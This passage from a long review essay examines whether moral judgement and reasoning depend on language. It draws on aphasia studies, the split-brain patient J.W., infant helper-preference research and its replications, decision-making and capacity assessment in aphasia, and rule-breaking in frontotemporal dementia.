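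Direct evidence about these puzzles in aphasia is thin. It consists mainly of two small and fairly old studies, with 37 aphasic patients between them:

- Glosser and Goodglass (1990), in *Disorders in executive control functions among aphasic and other brain-damaged patients*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other nonverbal tasks to 22 people with aphasia, 19 people with damage to the right hemisphere and no aphasia, and 49 healthy people. Among those with aphasia, people with damage confined to the frontal lobe did worse than the rest. People with right-hemisphere damage did worse still.
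- Purdy (2002), in *Executive function ability in persons with aphasia*, gave both tower puzzles, a maze test and card sorting to 15 people with aphasia and 12 healthy people. The two groups were about equally accurate on two of the four tests, but the people with aphasia were slower and less efficient on all of them.

Glosser and Goodglass concluded that the patients' problems with executive control were independent of their problems with language. The patients with right-hemisphere damage could speak but still did worst, which supports this conclusion, although the tasks may have been especially hard for them because they were visual and spatial. Purdy's results are compatible with a small contribution from language, but we would expect the same results if a stroke simply made people slower and less organised.

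Andrews and colleagues tested more people, 43 with strokes and 40 without, but did not group them by aphasia, and fewer than half of the strokes were confined to the left hemisphere. After adjustment for general mental state, the 14 people with frontal damage scored 25.9 out of 45. The other stroke patients scored 30.7, which was not reliably different from the 32.3 scored by people without strokes. So planning suffers when the frontal lobes are damaged, but it is largely unknown whether it also suffers from the loss of language.

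### Keeping a promise for a week

Suppose a woman's neighbour asks her, with gestures, for a lift to hospital in a week's time, and she nods. Her car is at the garage. To keep her promise she has to do several things, only some of which involve planning.

| Step | Does it need planning? | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand that her nod was a promise | No | None |
| See that she must collect the car first, and get cash for the mechanic before that | Yes | Tower puzzles |
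| Fit the errands around the garage's opening hours | Yes | Picture arrangement, in part |
| Remember on Saturday to go to the garage | Yes | None |
| Find another car when the repair runs late | Yes | Card sorting, in part |
| Turn down an invitation for the same morning | No, it needs self-control | None |
| Decide whether her child's fever is a good enough reason to cancel | No, it needs moral reasoning | None |

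The tower puzzles match the second step well, because getting the cash is a detour she has to make before she can do what she wants. The other matches are looser. Picture arrangement supplies all the events, whereas she has to think of them herself. In card sorting the examiner tells the player at once that a choice was wrong, but she may not find out that the repair is late until she asks.

The tower puzzle differs most from the woman's task in what has to be remembered. The puzzle takes minutes, and in Andrews and colleagues' version the player had a picture of the target. The woman has to remember her goal for a week without a picture of it. Most people would probably use words, repeating the plan to themselves or writing it on a calendar. Someone with severe aphasia would lose a good method but could still use others, such as drawing a car in the calendar's box for Saturday.

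Poor planning would mostly affect whether a person with aphasia keeps a promise, not whether she thinks she ought to. If she forgot, she might feel just as guilty as anyone else. Someone who saw only the broken promise could mistake a planning problem for indifference, especially if she could not explain what had happened.

### Matching things that look nothing alike

Understanding that a nod, a handshake and a signed contract can all be promises is a different ability from planning. It requires a category whose members look little alike. Lupyan and others believe words are especially useful for such categories. In one of his studies, people had to pick out either all the fruit or all the blue things from twenty pictures. Fruits share many features, such as being sweet and edible, but the blue things might share nothing except their colour, so people had to ignore everything else about them.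 A word may help people keep that one feature in mind.

Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language*, built a nonverbal test of this idea. The participant sees a picture and chooses which of four others goes with it best. In one trial the right answer is a weather forecaster, linked to the first picture by the idea of predicting. The researchers argued that how abstract a trial is depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Matching a pear with an apple is easy when the other choices are a hammer, a wrench and a screwdriver, because only the pear and the apple are edible. When the other choices are an artichoke, a carrot and an onion, all the pictures show food, so the person has to think about fruit in particular.

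To measure this, the researchers wrote 86 trials and recruited 1,000 people online to check and rate them. Some rated how alike the pictures looked. Others rated how often the pictured things occur in the same place, because people can easily connect a fork and a plate even though they look different. A trial counted as abstract if neither visual similarity nor occurring together pointed to the right answer.

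People with aphasia were less accurate and slower overall than a comparison group of similar age, education and gender. Any stroke could have that effect, so this difference alone is weak evidence about language. The group with aphasia also slowed down disproportionately as the trials became more abstract, which is more telling. The researchers had predicted a disproportionate loss of accuracy and confidence as well, but they single out the effect on speed. When participants were asked how confident they were in each answer, those who had more trouble producing language took longer to decide.

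The abstract trials also tended to be harder, and a brain injury might slow people more on anything hard. Langland-Hassan and colleagues tried to separate abstractness from difficulty statistically, but did not design the trials to be equally hard. They say the results provide "some support" for the view that language aids abstract thought, which seems about right. Slower answers suggest that the people with aphasia had lost something that helped them form the categories, not the ability to form them.

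The finding matters for morality because many moral concepts are abstract in this sense. Jumping a queue, rigging an exam and giving one child all the presents are all unfair, but they look different and happen in different places. Feeding a baby and turning up for jury service are both duties, but they have almost nothing visible in common. A person who has the word "unfair" can store all three unfair acts under it and learn from others that a fourth belongs there too. Without the word, they might still object to each act but take longer to notice what the acts have in common. That would make it harder to argue by analogy that one case is wrong for the same reason as another.

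Unfair acts often provoke the same resentment in the person who loses out, and this feeling might connect the acts even without a word for them. That may make moral categories easier in one respect than the pictures, since the pear and the apple don't provoke a shared feeling like this. Nobody seems to have used a test like this with moral categories, so it's unclear whether feelings can connect unfair acts as the word "unfair" does.

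### Do the preserved patients count?

Baldo and colleagues give two reasons why their findings differ from the famous case studies. One is that those studies mostly tested theory of mind, which may depend less on language than card sorting does. PH, for example, passed the belief tasks but did very badly on tests of executive function, including card sorting. This explanation has become much weaker since 2015, because SA and GS have done well at finding number rules, a task much like card sorting.

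Baldo and colleagues also argue that people such as SA are mainly agrammatic. Such people match single words to pictures far better than chance, so they keep many word meanings and perhaps some inner speech. Baldo and colleagues' own agrammatic patients mostly did well on both the cards and the picture stories, except for those who also had poor comprehension. The researchers therefore accept that people can reason without grammar, but they think losing meaningful words impairs reasoning.

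This objection is fair, because Kean and colleagues classify SA and GS as severely agrammatic, so the two cases show much more about grammar than about words. But it is hard to see how single words would be enough. To find the rule that turns [8 6 3] into [3 6 8 6 3], a person has to combine several operations in the right order, and silently saying "reverse" describes only part of the rule. Words might still have helped SA and GS remember which rules they had already tried.

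Baldo and colleagues also checked their own data for exceptions, people with severe comprehension problems who reasoned well. They found none on card sorting. On picture arrangement, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70%. They describe this as moderately impaired, but it is higher than the 60.8% average of the stroke patients without aphasia. One score is weak evidence, but it looks more like an exception than they suggest.

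Kean and colleagues reply that correlations such as Baldo's arise because strokes also damage areas next to the language network. In *Plasticity in high-order cognition* (2007), Varley had already urged researchers to pay attention to dissociations in profound aphasia. Baldo and colleagues controlled for lesion size, but this doesn't control for location. Controlling for size is also statistically difficult when the groups differ greatly. In the picture study, the average lesion was 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others, so there were few people with similar damage to compare across the groups.

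*Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia* provides some direct support for Kean and colleagues' reply. The test results of its 36 participants separated into several components, with executive functions distinct from the sounds of words, their meanings and verbal memory. This suggests that trouble with problem-solving can vary separately from trouble with language. But the study included only people who understood single words well, so it left out the patients on whom Baldo's argument depends.

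Kean and colleagues also have to explain why the people with Wernicke's aphasia did worst. If strokes impair card sorting by damaging planning areas in the frontal lobe, people with Broca's aphasia should have done worst, because their damage usually lies further forward. But their scores overlapped with those of people without aphasia. Kean and colleagues would have to attribute the impairment to damage further back. That is plausible, since the multiple demand network includes parts of the parietal lobe, but they would need evidence from scans of these patients. Baldo and colleagues accept that language and reasoning might depend on separate networks that overlap in the brain.

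The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that words can help people reason, and neither claims that reasoning is impossible without them. They disagree about whether these patients reason worse because of the language loss itself or because of damage to other parts of the brain.

### Which patients would decide it

Both sides want to study people who have lost words as well as grammar. Fedorenko told Scientific American that people with global aphasia are the most informative cases. Baldo and colleagues would choose people with chronic Wernicke's aphasia or similar problems. Their own samples included no one classified as having global aphasia.

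*Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study by van Mourik and colleagues, in which 17 people with global aphasia took nonverbal tests of attention, memory, recognition and intelligence. One subgroup had almost normal results, another had problems with attention and recognition, and the third was severely impaired on every test. How well they understood speech did not explain the differences. This seems inconsistent with the idea that losing meaningful language always ruins reasoning, though these were not the tests that Baldo's patients failed. Hinckley and Nash later repeated the study with 29 people and found that attention and memory were related to the severity of aphasia, but only four of their participants had severe aphasia.

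A decisive case would be a patient who failed to match single words to pictures, but whose scans showed that the stroke had spared the frontal and parietal areas involved in difficult tasks. The researchers would teach card sorting by demonstration, nodding or shaking their heads after each card. If even one such patient completed all six sorts, it would show that people can find and change rules without meaningful words. Baldo and colleagues suggest that anyone who understands the instructions for a theory-of-mind task probably has some language left. If they applied the same reasoning here, no patient's success could count against their view, so both sides would need to agree in advance on what counts as having lost language.

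A failure would be harder to interpret, because the scan might have missed some damage. Researchers could better show that language helps by following people in the months after a stroke to see whether card sorting improves when comprehension does. Baldo and colleagues suggest another test. Studies of healthy people indicate that talking to oneself helps European Americans with some nonverbal puzzles but can hinder East Asian Americans. If aphasia harms reasoning by disrupting inner speech, it should do less harm in East Asian patients, whereas culture should make little difference if the cause is damage to neighbouring areas.

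The same patients could take a moral version of the card test. The cards would show people sharing food or taking turns, and the hidden rule would be to separate fair scenes from unfair ones, regardless of the people, objects and places shown. If a patient who didn't understand the word "fair" found this rule, they would still have formed a moral category.

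## Moral judgement of scenes without words: a split-brain patient and infants

The study that comes closest to testing moral judgement without language involved J.W., a man who could speak. J.W., an American born in 1954, had epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1979, surgeons treated it by cutting his corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. People who have had this operation usually seem normal in daily life, but most information can no longer pass directly between their hemispheres.

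Researchers can therefore test the hemispheres separately. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and produces nearly all speech. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and has much less language, though it can handle a very simple question. When J.W. points with his left index finger, the answer comes from his right hemisphere.

### Puppets, a shelf and a box

Steckler and colleagues showed J.W. short plays without words, some with live puppets and some animated, in several sessions over a year. In each play, a protagonist tries to do something and two other characters affect whether it succeeds. In the basic plays, both characters act on purpose, one helping and the other hindering, for instance by keeping a box shut when the protagonist wants the toy inside. J.W. could get these right just by noticing who brought about the good result.

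The intention-only plays removed that clue. One of them goes like this:

1. The protagonist tries to put a toy on a high shelf.
2. One character deliberately knocks the shelf over, so the toy never gets there.
3. A red curtain marks the end of the scene, and the protagonist tries again.
4. The other character clumsily knocks the shelf over by accident.
5. J.W. watches both events a second time.
6. He sees a picture of each character, one above the other, and the researcher asks, "Who is nicer?"

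The protagonist fails either way, so J.W. can tell the characters apart only by their intentions, and the clumsy character is the better choice. In another play, one character tries to help open the box but fails. The other tries to keep it shut and also fails, so the protagonist gets the toy. Anyone judging by results would prefer the character who tried to keep the box shut.

| Hand J.W. pointed with | Hemisphere tested | Basic plays | Intention-only plays |
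|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 8 of 8 correct | 20 of 26 correct |
| Right | Left | 2 of 8 correct | 14 of 26 correct |

J.W. did better than chance on both kinds of play with his left hand (p = 0.008 and p = 0.009), but on neither with his right. Steckler and colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere is necessary and sufficient for intent-based judgement.

The evidence that the right hemisphere can make these judgements is stronger than the evidence that the left cannot. On the intention-only plays, a gap at least as large as 20 against 14 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The difference between the hemispheres comes mostly from the basic plays, which can be judged without considering intentions. But the question about language depends mainly on how well J.W. did with his left hand, and a score of 20 out of 26 is unlikely to be due to chance.

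### How much language did the right hemisphere have?

J.W.'s right hemisphere had to understand "Who is nicer?", so it had some language. At least two split-brain patients have learned to name things that researchers showed only to the right hemisphere, although it is hard to rule out that the left hemisphere picked up clues and did the naming. But J.W. still had to watch the two characters to tell which one had knocked the shelf over on purpose. Knowing the word "nice" would not tell him that, even if the word held the category together for him, as someone who thinks words do this could argue.

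A more serious problem is that both hemispheres saw the plays. Researchers can show a brief image to one hemisphere by flashing it to one side of where the patient is looking, but this doesn't work with a film. J.W.'s left hemisphere could in principle have followed the story in words and influenced his left hand, perhaps through a change in posture or expression. He scored at chance with his right hand, but this doesn't rule out such influence, because the left hemisphere may still have understood the plays. Steckler and colleagues suspect that it interpreted the question differently.

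The method also assumes that each hand's responses come from one hemisphere. Some researchers have questioned this because they found patients who could respond with either hand to things shown to either hemisphere. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* supports the traditional view. In that study, patients with a completely severed corpus callosum did well when the stimulus was shown to the hemisphere that controlled the response, but poorly when it was shown to the other hemisphere. Steckler and colleagues also excluded the few trials in which the wrong hemisphere tried to respond.

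J.W. is also a single case, and such results do not always hold in later patients. Corballis (2010) describes a split-brain patient who could mentally rotate objects only with the right hemisphere. Later tests of other patients did not find the ability in either hemisphere, perhaps because their right hemispheres had too little language to follow the instructions. The same could happen if researchers showed the puppet plays to other split-brain patients.

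J.W. had also lived for about 25 years with connected hemispheres and normal language. Like Brother John during his spells, he may have drawn on what he had learned partly through words.

### Is "nicer" a moral question?

Steckler and colleagues attribute J.W.'s poor performance with his right hand, even on the basic plays, to the ambiguity of "nice", which can mean friendly, pleasant or good-looking. Earlier studies had asked split-brain patients directly whether an act was morally acceptable. In this study, each hemisphere had to interpret "nicer" for itself, and the researchers suggest that only the right hemisphere took it as a moral question by default.

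But if "nicer" is vague enough to explain the left hemisphere's results, J.W.'s choices with his left hand may also express less than moral judgement. He may only have liked one character more. Liking people who mean well is close to moral judgement, but it doesn't include the thought that the other character did something wrong or deserves blame. People often like a colleague but disapprove of something the colleague has done.

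Steckler and colleagues consider a related objection, that the right hemisphere responded to something good or bad associated with each character. They reply that results are usually more noticeable than intentions, so a crude response should have followed the results, but J.W.'s choices did not. This is a good reply to the idea that he was tracking who got the toy, but he might still have reacted to the look of a hostile movement, though recognising a movement as hostile is already a way of reading an intention.

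In a future study, the researcher could avoid the question altogether by showing the basic plays, nodding whenever the patient pointed to the helper, and then showing the intention-only plays without feedback. A patient who had learned only to choose whoever brought about a good result would pick the wrong character in the second box play. SA and GS, the men who found the hidden number rules, could probably take this test, and their damage is to language itself.

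### The same man judging stories

J.W. judged differently in an earlier study that used words. Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010), in *Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, read stories aloud to six patients and 22 other people. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of the patients, including J.W., and only part of it in the other three. In one story, a woman named Grace gives someone a powder she believes is sugar, but it is poison. In another version, she believes it is poison, but it is sugar. Participants said whether her action was "permissible" or "forbidden". Because they answered aloud, the researchers assumed that the patients' answers came from the left hemisphere.

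When a person's belief conflicted with the result of their action, the patients judged by the belief only 31% of the time, compared with 72% for the other participants. The difference was largest for accidental harms, which the patients judged by belief 11% of the time and the others 61%. J.W. judged every accident by its result. For failed attempts to do harm, the patients judged by belief 51% of the time and the others 83%.

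Poor understanding of the stories doesn't seem to explain this. The patients expressed no confusion about the task, and J.W. had the highest IQ of the five whose scores were available. He and another patient, V.P., also heard stories about social blunders, such as telling somebody that you dislike a bowl they gave you as a wedding present. Both answered every question that checked whether they had followed these stories, but V.P. noticed only six of the ten blunders and J.W. only four. Six people with a similar education noticed all ten.

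Miller and colleagues had expected patients with a completely cut corpus callosum to have trouble. Working out other people's beliefs seems to rely on the right temporo-parietal junction, and in these patients its output could not reach the hemisphere that speaks. But patients with a partial cut did just as badly, even though their scans suggested that the fibres from this area were intact. This makes the explanation in terms of left and right less clear than J.W.'s scores suggest. The cut may have gone further than the scans showed, or the area may depend on others further forward.

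These results show that people can speak fluently and follow a story yet leave intentions, which most adults consider essential, out of their moral judgement. This isn't evidence that language gets in the way of considering intentions, because the format also changed between the two studies, from stories to plays, and the question changed from whether one act was permissible to which of two characters was nicer. The stories contained too much language to give to J.W.'s right hemisphere, so no one knows how it would have judged Grace.

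Relatives rarely report that split-brain patients judge people strangely at home. Miller and colleagues think that patients compensate by reasoning slowly and deliberately when they have more time. If so, and if the left hemisphere does some of this reasoning in words, language might give them another way to reach ordinary judgements.

### Choices and the reasons people give for them

Miller and colleagues had the impression that patients sensed when their judgements were not quite right, because the patients often defended those judgements without being asked. In one story, a waitress serves sesame seeds to a customer, falsely believing that they will cause a harmful allergic reaction. J.W. called this permissible. A few moments later he added, "Sesame seeds are tiny little things. They don't hurt nobody." He volunteered five such defences in 24 stories.

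His explanations of the puppet plays were stranger. When asked why he had chosen one character with his right hand, he said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted. Another time he said that the box had moved most during that character's scene. Steckler and colleagues accept that these may have been his real reasons or that he may have made them up afterwards. In another experiment with split-brain patients, a dot appeared at random in one of two places, 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The left hemisphere kept trying to work out a pattern, whereas the right learned to choose the more frequent place every time. This makes it more plausible that J.W. invented his reasons, but it doesn't show that he did.

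In either case, J.W.'s ability to give reasons was separate from his ability to make ordinary judgements. He made mostly ordinary choices with his left hand but had no way to explain them. His right-hand choices appeared random, yet he explained some of them fluently. Anyone who assessed him only by what he said would have missed the better judgements. Similarly, when people with aphasia have difficulty explaining a choice, the difficulty may not reflect poor judgement.

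People with healthy brains also have trouble explaining some of their moral judgements. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave 332 people pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge in front of the boxcar, so that hitting him slows it down.
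- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar will hit him.

Each saves five people but kills one man. Evan uses the man to stop the boxcar, whereas for Dennis the harm to the man is a side effect. On average, participants rated Evan's action as less permissible, and they made the same distinction in five other pairs of cases.

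The researchers then showed people two of their own answers side by side and asked them to explain the difference. For pairs like Evan and Dennis, only 32% of the explanations could account for the answers. In 22%, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the cases. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button. When one harm came from an action and the other from a failure to act, 81% of the explanations were adequate. When the difference was whether the person causing the harm touched the victim, 60% were adequate, though some people who noticed this difference rejected it as morally irrelevant.

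The participants had normal language, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. If they had consciously applied the rule that using someone is worse than harming them as a side effect, most should have been able to state it. It seems more likely that they made the distinction intuitively. Cushman and colleagues are more cautious about the 81%, because people may not have worked out the rule about actions until the researchers asked for a reason.

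This is evidence that people can follow a moral rule without putting it into words. It is weaker evidence that they could follow it without language, because the participants read every dilemma, and people also follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, even though grammar is part of language.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Steckler and colleagues took their plays from research on babies. If babies who understand no sentences can judge helpers and hinderers, then moral judgement begins before language, something J.W.'s case cannot show.

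Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies of six and ten months a character repeatedly trying to climb a steep hill. A helper bumped it up the hill, and a hinderer bumped it down. The babies preferred the helper to the hinderer. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both drawn to helping and put off by hindering. The science journalist Jason Goldman, writing about the study, quotes its main argument for a link with morality, which is that the babies had no stake in what happened and were judging how one stranger treated another. Hamlin later went further, arguing in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* for an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life.

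Other psychologists suspected a simpler explanation. The climber bounced, and babies might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations and concluded that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which is a sign of what it was trying to do. More recently, *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that babies take helping as a sign that the helper cares about that particular character, which is different from judging that the helper is good.

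The bigger problem is that other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference at all:

- Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a box play in which 75% of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. Neither attempt reproduced the result.
- Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the hill study. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, exactly what chance would produce.
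- A consortium called ManyBabies then tested hundreds of infants in 37 laboratories with a single method that had worked before. It did not find the preference either.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hamlin, look back on the ManyBabies result in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They say it is hard to tell whether babies lack the preference, the method failed to reveal it, or something else interfered, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They also point out that a baby may look longer at one thing than another out of preference, interest, surprise or confusion.

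Some evidence still favours the original finding. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies a puppet that dropped a ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back, and another always ran off with it. The babies watched at home over a video call, and 22 of 24 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that the preference is robust.

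The 37-laboratory study should count for more than the meta-analyses, at least for babies reaching for a character in the hill scene. One meta-analysis dates from 2018, years before that large replication, and pooling small studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish failures. The ball scene may well work better, but the new result comes from one small group, is based on looking instead of reaching, and still needs to be repeated by independent laboratories.

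Even if the preference is real, it may be quite limited. Woo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other was always helpful or always unhelpful. Adults would easily prefer a rabbit that usually gives the ball back to one that never does. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the babies had any preference. When the odd act came first instead of last, the babies showed no sign of a preference.

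So the puppet studies no longer strongly support the claim that babies make moral judgements before they have language. They don't show that moral judgement needs language either, since a baby might fail because of a poor memory for who did what. In an earlier study that Woo and colleagues describe, infants of 15 to 18 months preferred the character that had helped more, even though it had not always helped. Children of that age are also learning their first words, so it is hard to tell from studies of hearing children whether language or age made the difference.

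## Following norms and making decisions with aphasia or frontotemporal dementia

Judging puppets in a laboratory is very different from behaving decently in everyday life. People with severe aphasia seem mostly to follow ordinary social rules, though almost nobody has measured this. People with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, the form of the disease that first changes personality and conduct, often break these rules while they can still speak and state many of them. The two groups suggest that either language or norm compliance can be impaired without the other, but the evidence is much better for the dementia than for the aphasia.

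### Everyday conduct in severe aphasia

Evidence about how people with global aphasia behave comes from scattered observations. Brother John showed his ticket and arranged for a colleague to feed his guests, but he lost his language for only a few hours at a time. The people with global or severe agrammatic aphasia cooperated with their partners in the two-token board game, though a laboratory game offers little opportunity to behave badly. There seems to be no controlled study of whether people with global aphasia follow social rules in daily life.

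Research on stroke in general doesn't fill the gap. Njomboro (2017), in *Social Cognition Deficits*, points out that clinicians usually learn about a patient's social conduct from relatives or infer it from tests of other abilities, and considers both sources inadequate. Relatives often say that a brain injury has made someone more self-centred or quarrelsome. Njomboro attributes most such changes to damage in the widespread brain areas used to read emotions and understand others. Phineas Gage, the most famous patient of this kind, behaved badly after his injury although his language remained largely intact. So even if some people with aphasia become inconsiderate after a stroke, language loss may not be the reason.

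The lack of complaints about people with global aphasia is modest evidence that they behave normally. The condition is a well-known result of large left-hemisphere strokes, so if it regularly led people to take food from other patients' trays or undress in corridors, standard descriptions would probably mention this. But many people with global aphasia are also partly paralysed and depend on carers, which gives them fewer chances to break rules, and they cannot insult or lie to anyone in words. They may also seem rude when they are not, because they cannot say "thank you" or "sorry".

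Researchers could gather better evidence without new technology by asking nurses to record whether patients with aphasia wait their turn, respect other people's belongings and try to make amends after knocking something over. The nurses could record the same behavior in patients with right-hemisphere strokes of similar size, who have comparable disabilities but can usually speak.

### Choosing a present and placing bets

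In *Decision-making and aphasia*, Suleman (2017) tested 16 people with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke and 16 healthy people of similar age and education. Of the people with aphasia, eight had Broca's aphasia, seven mainly had trouble finding words, and one had Wernicke's aphasia. None had global aphasia.

In the first task, participants heard a two-minute conversation between an elderly couple and their son, with a transcript to read, and then chose a present for the couple from a list of eight. Shares were a poor choice because the father disapproved of them as a form of gambling. Gardening equipment was also a poor choice because the couple had arthritis and no longer gardened. Afterwards, an examiner asked the participants what they had considered, how the presents compared and what the drawbacks might be.

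The other two tasks needed very little language. In the card game, participants made 100 choices from four decks. Two decks made money over time and two lost it, and participants had to discover which were which. In the dice game, they bet on 18 throws. They could bet on a single number to win $1,000 or on up to four numbers to win much less, and the screen showed the possible gains and losses. A bet counted as safe if it had at least an even chance of winning.

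| Measure | People with aphasia | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the present (highest score = 1) | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Explaining the choice (highest score = 1) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Card game, share of good choices | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Dice game, safe bets minus risky bets | 5.6 | 10.1 |

The thesis figures support a weaker conclusion than the University of Alberta's news article about the research, which says that both groups chose accurately. Suleman calls the difference between the groups in choosing a present significant, but its p value of 0.037 is above the cut-off of 0.025 that Suleman had set. The study had too few people to show whether those with aphasia chose somewhat worse or equally well.

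Their trouble explaining their choices is much clearer. People with more severe aphasia tended to give poorer explanations (a correlation of 0.76), but severity was almost unrelated to how suitable their presents were (0.06). This resembles the gap between J.W.'s choices and the reasons he gave for them.

Three of the poorer choices show how hard it is to judge a decision without hearing the reasons. One man with aphasia chose shares because "mom and dad want money". He had probably missed the father's objection, which comes late in the recording. A woman with aphasia also chose shares, though she had understood the objection. A healthy man chose gardening equipment despite the couple's arthritis and said "it would be good for their health." Suleman suspects that both the woman and the healthy man had trouble suppressing a first idea, but accepts that the man was also acting on his values,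 because he could say so. The woman may have had an equally good reason that she could not put into words.

The two groups scored equally on the card game, but they may have done so in different ways, the healthy participants by exploring and the people with aphasia by guessing. Neither group learned to prefer the better decks, as healthy people normally do. After 40 cards, the healthy participants could point out the better decks, yet they kept trying the others, perhaps to work out when the penalties would come. The people with aphasia never ranked the decks consistently.

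On the dice game, average scores differed greatly between people with mild aphasia and those with more severe aphasia. The nine people with mild aphasia averaged 10.4, about the same as the healthy group. The seven with moderate or severe aphasia averaged −0.6, meaning they made about as many risky bets as safe ones. One of these seven told the researcher that she had decided to "go big or go home", so she at least knew she was gambling. Seven people are too few to show whether severe aphasia makes people bet badly, and those with worse aphasia may also have had larger strokes.

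Kim told the university that people with aphasia can still make decisions normally when the task demands little language. But Suleman concluded that the tests without language neither support nor refute this, which fits the numbers better. Choosing the present is the only task that comes close to a moral decision, because participants had to put the couple's wishes ahead of their own tastes, though a bad choice wouldn't have wronged anyone.

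### When an assessment relies on speech

Difficulty explaining a choice can have legal consequences. Adults are normally presumed able to run their own lives, but after a stroke someone may question a person's capacity to make a particular decision. An assessor considers whether the person can understand the relevant information, weigh it, appreciate the consequences and communicate a choice. In Alberta, assessors separately consider areas such as health care, money and where to live, so a person may have capacity in one area but not in another.

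Assessors rely heavily on an interview that requires more than yes-or-no answers. The interview resembles the part of the gift task on which people with aphasia did worst. A person who knows she wants to go home and has thought about the stairs and the risk of falling may fail the interview because she cannot describe those thoughts.

One of Suleman's participants shows how a score can miss what a person means. The man with the most severe aphasia in the group was asked to give five important facts about the elderly couple. He walked to a world map on the wall and pointed to Mexico, apparently to show that he would send them somewhere sunny. He got no points because he had not answered the question. A man with much milder aphasia also got none, because he said little more than that the couple were nice. The two men ended up with the same overall score for their explanations, although only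 the first had communicated a definite plan. If he had been given pictures to point at, the examiner might have found out why he thought a holiday would suit the couple.

Assessors can help people with aphasia through supported conversation, in which a trained partner uses short sentences, writes down key words, draws, and offers pictures for the person to point to. Suppose a woman must decide between going home and moving into a care home. The assessor could lay out photographs of both, add pictures of the stairs and of a nurse, and let her sort them into advantages and disadvantages. Because the pictures stay on the table, she doesn't have to remember all the options. Suleman cites research by Aura Kagan and colleagues showing that people with aphasia reveal more of their competence when their partners use these methods.

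Support also creates a risk that the partner will steer the answer, for example by drawing one option more attractively. The assessor can reduce this risk by asking again later with the pictures in a different order, or by suggesting the wrong answer to see whether the person objects. Some people will still fail because they don't understand the decision, even with support. Failure with support is better evidence of a problem with decision-making than failure without it, which may instead reflect difficulty speaking.

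Clinicians who treat aphasia tend to believe that their patients can make decisions. Suleman describes a study in which nine Australian speech-language pathologists recalled 21 patients whose capacity to make decisions had been questioned. The pathologists were confident in every case that the patient had this capacity. Their opinions are useful because they know how to communicate with such patients, but they chose which cases to describe, and nobody checked their opinions against an independent test.

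### Knowing the rules and breaking them

An interview can mislead an assessor in the opposite way when a person has behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, because the person may talk sensibly about rules they no longer follow. Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with this condition, and concluded that they typically still know moral rules but respond to them with much less emotion. In one of the studies, 26 people with frontotemporal dementia knew moral norms and could judge dilemmas in which the harm was impersonal, but they differed from healthy people and from people with Alzheimer's disease on dilemmas that usually provoke a quick emotional response.

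Frontotemporal dementia often changes people's conduct drastically. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of behaviour that breaks the law or risks doing so. On average, 53% of people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia had behaved in this way, compared with 12% of people with Alzheimer's disease. The behaviour ranged from homicide and theft to speeding and urinating in public, and the studies measured it in different ways, but loose definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

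General mental decline doesn't explain the gap well either, because people with Alzheimer's disease also decline but are much less likely to commit crimes than people with frontotemporal dementia. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* describes a Swedish study of 220 patients whose diagnoses were confirmed from brain tissue. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, 42% of those with frontotemporal dementia had committed criminal acts, against 15% of those with Alzheimer's disease. The groups differed less in merely inappropriate behaviour, such as rude remarks (75% against 56%).

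Missing emotions probably account for part of this. *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy* cites laboratory studies in which patients showed far less embarrassment than usual. Embarrassment prompts people to apologise and avoid repeating what they did. Capitani and colleagues also describe a study in which 26 patients made normal decisions about moral dilemmas, but 61.5% of them said they felt "extremely good" after the hardest ones. Somebody who feels fine after deciding to sacrifice a person can still give the right answer, but has lost one of the things that normally hold people back in real life.

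The patients also judge intentions unusually. *Comparing moral judgments of patients with frontotemporal dementia and frontal stroke* (2014) used stories like the one about Grace and the powder, in which a person's intention can conflict with the outcome. According to Capitani and colleagues, the study compared healthy people with 19 people who had behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia and eight who had frontal damage.

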